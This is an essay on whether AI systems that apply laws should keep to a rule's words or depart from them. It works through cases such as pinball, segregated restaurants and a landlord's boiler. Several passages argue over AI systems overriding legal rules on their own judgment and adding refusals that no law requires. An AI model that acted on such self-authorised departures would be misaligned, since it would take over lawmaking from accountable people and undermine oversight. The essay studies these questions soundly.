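1. In a democracy, only people who answer to the public should change what the law requires.
2. A system that replaces a rule's words with its own estimate of what the public accepts changes what the law requires.
3. The system does not answer to the public.

It follows that the system should keep to the words. O'Keefe and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that, in a republic, the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. In the United States, for example, a bill must pass through bodies that different electorates choose, while a developer's values go through no similar process. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. Many people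 concluded that the company was imposing its politics on them. Boeglin suspects that users will accept a refusal more readily if the system's reason is legal than if it is purely ethical.

Kolt and colleagues also worry about circularity. If AI systems help shape the law that governs them, they are in effect writing it without any authority to do so.

The second premise is the weakest. A system that applies the words must still decide what "vehicle" means, so it has to contribute something, and the question is how much it may contribute. *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, a summary of Scalia's essay by the Federalist Society, an American conservative legal organisation, quotes his remark that a judge seems to be legislating when he has neither a solid textual anchor nor "an established social norm" from which to derive a general rule. Cyclists' years of using the park's main avenue might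 amount to such a norm, but a model's guess at how residents would answer a survey does not.

Bhatia argues that Scalia's approach to statutes rests on equal treatment and predictability, and that popular sovereignty and the separation of powers can't support it. If that is right, a textualist can drop the argument about lawmaking and still appeal to equal treatment and predictability. Hardly anyone thinks the letter of the law should be followed without limit. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must clearly refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they warn that a system that picked and chose among ordinary laws could erode the rule of law.

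### Unequal discretion

Officials who are allowed to bend a rule bend it more readily for some people than for others. A system that learns leniency from their decisions will also learn whom they favour. It should instead apply the rule as written to everybody, so that it can't repeat that pattern.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Sympathy for the defendant seems to have swayed the federal judges in the war crimes appeal, although a larger experiment found no such effect. In Washington, the officials who ignored the acts of 1872 and 1873 were lenient to restaurants at the expense of Black customers. Scalia thinks people resent this kind of inequality more than a poor rule. He writes that children will accept no television in the afternoon, or none at all, but not a brother or sister watching when they can't.

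A rule applied literally to everyone can still burden people unequally. A fine for sleeping in a railway station falls mostly on people who have nowhere else to sleep, however evenly the station uses its cameras to enforce it. A council can also use a gate to enforce a by-law literally at one park and leave another park without one. And a lenient rule can treat people as equally as a strict one, as British speeding thresholds do for drivers caught on camera. So the argument from equal treatment counts against leniency that follows no rule, but it gives no reason to prefer a strictly applied 30 mph limit to a 35 mph threshold that applies to everyone.

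### Laws ahead of practice

Legislators pass some laws to end common practices. An AI system that interprets such a law by what people do, or by what the majority accepts, will allow the conduct the law was meant to end. For these laws, at least, it should follow the text.

Desegregation is the standard example, and Washington's restaurants show how long a practice can persist despite the law. Scalia describes how a firm rule helps a judge resist public opinion. Suppose the police kept a defendant's lawyer out of an identification line-up, and the public hates the defendant. A judge can free him more easily by citing earlier cases that plainly require it than by announcing that, on balance, the exclusion may have mattered. An AI system that tracked public acceptance would be less able than the judge to resist public opinion, since its designers would have built it to yield.

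This is a strong argument against using practice or majority opinion as a guide, but it doesn't favour the letter of a law over its purpose. A law against racial discrimination is meant to end it, so a reader who considers that purpose might enforce the law more fully than a literal reader would. If a restaurant claimed to comply by serving Black customers at a hatch in the back wall, only the reader who considered the purpose would be sure to object.

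Telling these laws apart from dead ones is harder. Connecticut's ban on contraceptives was also clearly worded and almost universally disobeyed, but unlike the Washington acts, it didn't protect identifiable people from harm. A system can't learn this difference by counting violations, and the text may not show it either.

### Checking the system's work

Somebody has to check an AI system's decisions, and this is easier when the system applies rules literally. A checker can compare a decision with the words of a rule, but to check an estimate of purpose or acceptance she has to redo the estimate, and she may reasonably get a different answer. Scalia argues similarly that critics find it very hard to show a conflict between two judicial opinions that each rest on "the totality of the circumstances", whereas a judge who announces a rule has bound himself in the next case. O'Keefe and colleagues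 add that people can assess legal arguments more easily than ethical ones, and that the law has procedures for settling the disputes that remain.

The 52 speeding programs show the limits of this, because an auditor with only the statute could not have said which number of tickets was right.

A system that departs from the words could partly offset the difficulty by giving reasons, as American agencies must. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, but acknowledge that current methods of explaining a model's output often fail to capture what produced it. Testing seems more dependable. Once its council had agreed on the answers, a town could test its gate on the same hundred arrivals every month and compare the results with those answers. This would work for a purposive system as well as a literal one.

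### What the legislature enacted

The first argument for departing from the letter turns the appeal to the legislature around:

1. Legislators write many rules more broadly than they expect officials to enforce them.
2. What they enact is the rule together with the leniency they expect.
3. A system that applies every word removes the leniency.

On this view, applying a law literally replaces the enacted law with a harsher one. The first premise has good support. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that broad rules are easier to draft and administer, so officials adopt them without expecting anyone to enforce their full scope. The speeding fines calculated earlier show how much difference this can make.

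The second premise is more doubtful, because legislators vote on words, and different members may expect different amounts of leniency. If their expectations were part of the law, a Washington restaurant could have defended itself by claiming that nobody in 1873 expected prosecutions. Full enforcement would surprise the legislators who wrote the rule, but we can't infer from this how much leniency they would have authorised. Their surprise is therefore a better reason for a town to consult today's legislators before switching the system on than to let the system decide how lenient to be.

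### Cases that nobody foresaw

Every text is eventually applied to a case its drafters did not consider, and following the words then can defeat their purpose or cause serious harm. A system that can recognise such a case should depart from the words. Scalia concedes that every rule has "a few corners that do not quite fit" and that only courts free of such rules could do perfect justice, but he thinks perfection is one value among several and that lawyers overrate it.

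The law already excuses some departures from its letter. A necessity defence can excuse a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. Kolt and colleagues note that breaking the law can even be morally desirable, as in some civil disobedience. An AI system that could never break a law would have to obey it even in these cases.

But the argument holds only if the system recognises the right cases. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that an AI agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. They consider having the agent predict how a court would decide instead. The prediction would have to exclude ways of winning that have no bearing on legality, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. It would also be of little help with the many rules on government conduct that never come before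 a court.

Schauer's account in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, which he calls presumptive positivism, suggests a more modest way to depart from the letter. In the legal systems we know best, he says, a limited set of rules from recognised sources has presumptive but not conclusive force. A gate system on this model would start from the ban on vehicles and open for an ambulance because the reason was overwhelming, but stay shut for a driver who was late for lunch. The cargo bike falls between the two. The presumption makes exceptions rarer, but someone must still decide how strong a reason has to be to override the rule. Schauer also treats whether we ought to have such a system as a separate question from whether we do.

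### A charge against almost anyone

If nearly everyone has broken some law, whoever directs enforcement can find a charge against anyone he dislikes. An AI system makes the search cheap. Suppose there are 300 obscure rules and a person has a 1% chance of having broken each, independently of the others. The chance that she has broken at least one is:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A mayor who wanted to silence a journalist could tell the system to search five years of her records for violations. Every charge it found would be correct on the text, so an audit of its readings would find no errors. Neely's objection to reviving a dead law against one person is stronger when there are 300 such laws to choose from.

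A defender of literal readings can answer that the problem is selective enforcement. If the system enforced every rule against everyone, including public officials, nobody could use it to target particular people, and voters would soon demand repeal. That is true in principle, but courts and police have limited capacity, so someone would still choose which charges to pursue.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a different reason for optimism. If AI agents reliably obey the law, the state has less reason to investigate them, and officials have fewer chances to misuse what they learn about the people the agents work for. This helps only with what the agents do. The journalist is exposed by her own conduct and by a system that watches people, so her case counts against literal enforcement but not against literal obedience.

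### Losing support for the law

People who see a system punish harmless breaches may lose respect for the law, and then obey its sensible rules less willingly or stop helping the police. If so, literal enforcement could reduce compliance overall. This argument is plausible because, according to Kolt and colleagues, legal rules get their authority partly from broad support for the institutions that make and enforce them.

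The argument that strict enforcement weakens support for the law is also the one with the least evidence here. Speeding fell sharply where New York put cameras in school zones, so strict enforcement at least didn't provoke open defiance at those sites. But that drop is weak evidence of what drivers thought of the law or how they behaved elsewhere. Leniency may also weaken support, if people who keep to the rules watch others break them without penalty. A town could find out how strictness affects support by surveying residents before and after it installed a strict gate.

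### Five middle positions and three cases

Most proposals fall between applying every word and following the system's own judgement. Three cases help compare them. In the first, an AI system controls the machines in a South Carolina arcade, and a 16-year-old wants to play pinball, which state law still forbids. In the second, a Washington restaurant in 1950 uses an AI system to take bookings and wants it to refuse Black customers, as the restaurant's neighbours do. In the third, a landlord who wants his tenants to leave tells the system that manages his building to schedule boiler repairs for the coldest nights of winter. He gives proper notice each time, and we can suppose that no law forbids it.

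| What the system does | Pinball | Restaurant | Boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps strictly to the law itself but doesn't enforce it on others | Starts the machine, unless helping a minor to play would be an offence | Takes the booking | Schedules the repairs |
| Departs from the text only towards leniency | Starts the machine | May let the restaurant refuse | Schedules the repairs |
| Applies tolerances that the authorities have published | Starts the machine if the police have said they will not act | Takes the booking, unless the city has published a tolerance for refusals | Schedules the repairs |
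| Refers conflicts to a human authority | Waits for an answer | Depends on whom it asks | Depends on whether it asks anyone besides the landlord |
| Applies the text until legislators reform it | Keeps the machine locked | Takes the booking | Schedules the repairs until a new law forbids it |

Boeglin proposes only that the law guide what an AI system itself does, and leaves aside whether it should resolve disputes that bind other people. This works well in the restaurant case, because refusing a booking would be the system's own act. The proposal doesn't cover a waiter who turns the customer away at the door. The distinction between following the law and enforcing it is less clear in the pinball case. If starting the machine counts as helping with an offence, a system that applies the law strictly but only to its own conduct will keep the machine locked, and the boy is no better off than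 if the system had set out to enforce the law.

If an AI system departs from the letter only towards leniency, nobody it judges gets a harsher result than the text allows, but other people can be harmed. Excusing a restaurant's segregation, for example, harms the customer. Lenient departures are defensible if the system may excuse only breaches that injure nobody else, a limit that resembles Neely's rule that a law against acts wrong in themselves can't lapse. Under that limit, the system could excuse playing pinball but not segregation. Speeding is harder to classify because most of it injures nobody but some of it kills people.

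Publishing the tolerances answers much of the complaint about planning, since people can read a threshold as easily as a limit. It also lets people challenge leniency. Washington's officials would have had to state in writing that they licensed restaurants that broke the law, and opponents might have taken that document to court well before 1953. But officials who saw nothing wrong with segregation might have published it anyway. British police chiefs have also found that people tend to treat a published tolerance as the new limit.

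Asking did better than guessing in the park calculation, but that example assumed that whoever answered knew the right answer. In the restaurant case, the owner would have told the system to refuse the customer, and a licensing official would probably have agreed. Even judges disagreed about whether the acts were still enforceable. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a single district judge might change how every law-following agent in the country reads a statute. They propose sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country, modelled on the three-judge panels that hear some American election cases.

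Boeglin's answer to bad laws is to reform the text, which respects the legislature more than any of the other positions does. But legislators have had little to gain from repealing a law nobody enforces. A system that applies laws literally might change that, because people would complain if pinball machines were locked across the state. In Washington, the text needed no reform, and restaurant owners who wanted to keep excluding people would have had to ask publicly for its repeal. Reform works less well in the boiler case, because legislators may well ban the landlord's trick, but probably not until his tenants have spent a winter without heating.

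None of the five positions reliably protects those tenants. Four of them start from a rule, and the landlord has broken none. The fifth, referral, helps only if it reaches someone who cares about the tenants and has power over the landlord. Boeglin discusses the legal scholar Bryan Casey's prediction that profit-seeking firms will build robots to minimise liability without regard to morality, and such a robot would schedule the repairs. Boeglin thinks this leaves too little room for ethics beyond the law, and Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum that other approaches must add to.

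The system therefore needs a further instruction, such as a duty not to help with serious harm to others. Someone other than the legislature would write that instruction, so the objection about lawmaking still applies. It is weaker here because a system that declines to schedule the repairs doesn't make them illegal, and the landlord can still ring the engineer himself. But if every building system declined, the effect would be close to that of a housing law made by the systems' developers.

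### Facts and authority

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could find out whether people plan around the text or around practice, whether a system treats similar people more equally than officials do, whether auditors agree more often about literal readings, and whether strict enforcement makes people less willing to obey. Researchers could also investigate whether a statute's drafters expected leniency, though the records may be too sparse to show this.

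Other disagreements would remain even with complete evidence. If historians proved that the drafters expected police to ignore most breaches, lawyers could still dispute whether that expectation binds anyone. A perfect survey might show that 90% of residents would admit the woman on the cargo bike, but it would not determine whether the gate system may act on that, or only the warden, or only the council. Nor would evidence settle who may declare the pinball law dead, who sets a tolerance, or who answers when the system refers a case.

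Schauer sees rules as devices for allocating power, which explains why evidence about accuracy can't settle these questions. Suppose the by-law's words give the right result for 90 arrivals in every 100, and a system free to depart from them gets 95 right. Someone who accepts both figures can still object that nobody gave the system the power to decide, and that the people affected by its five mistakes have no councillor to blame. The council could meet that objection by voting to give the system a defined power to depart from the words, but it would still have to test the gate to check the figure of 95.
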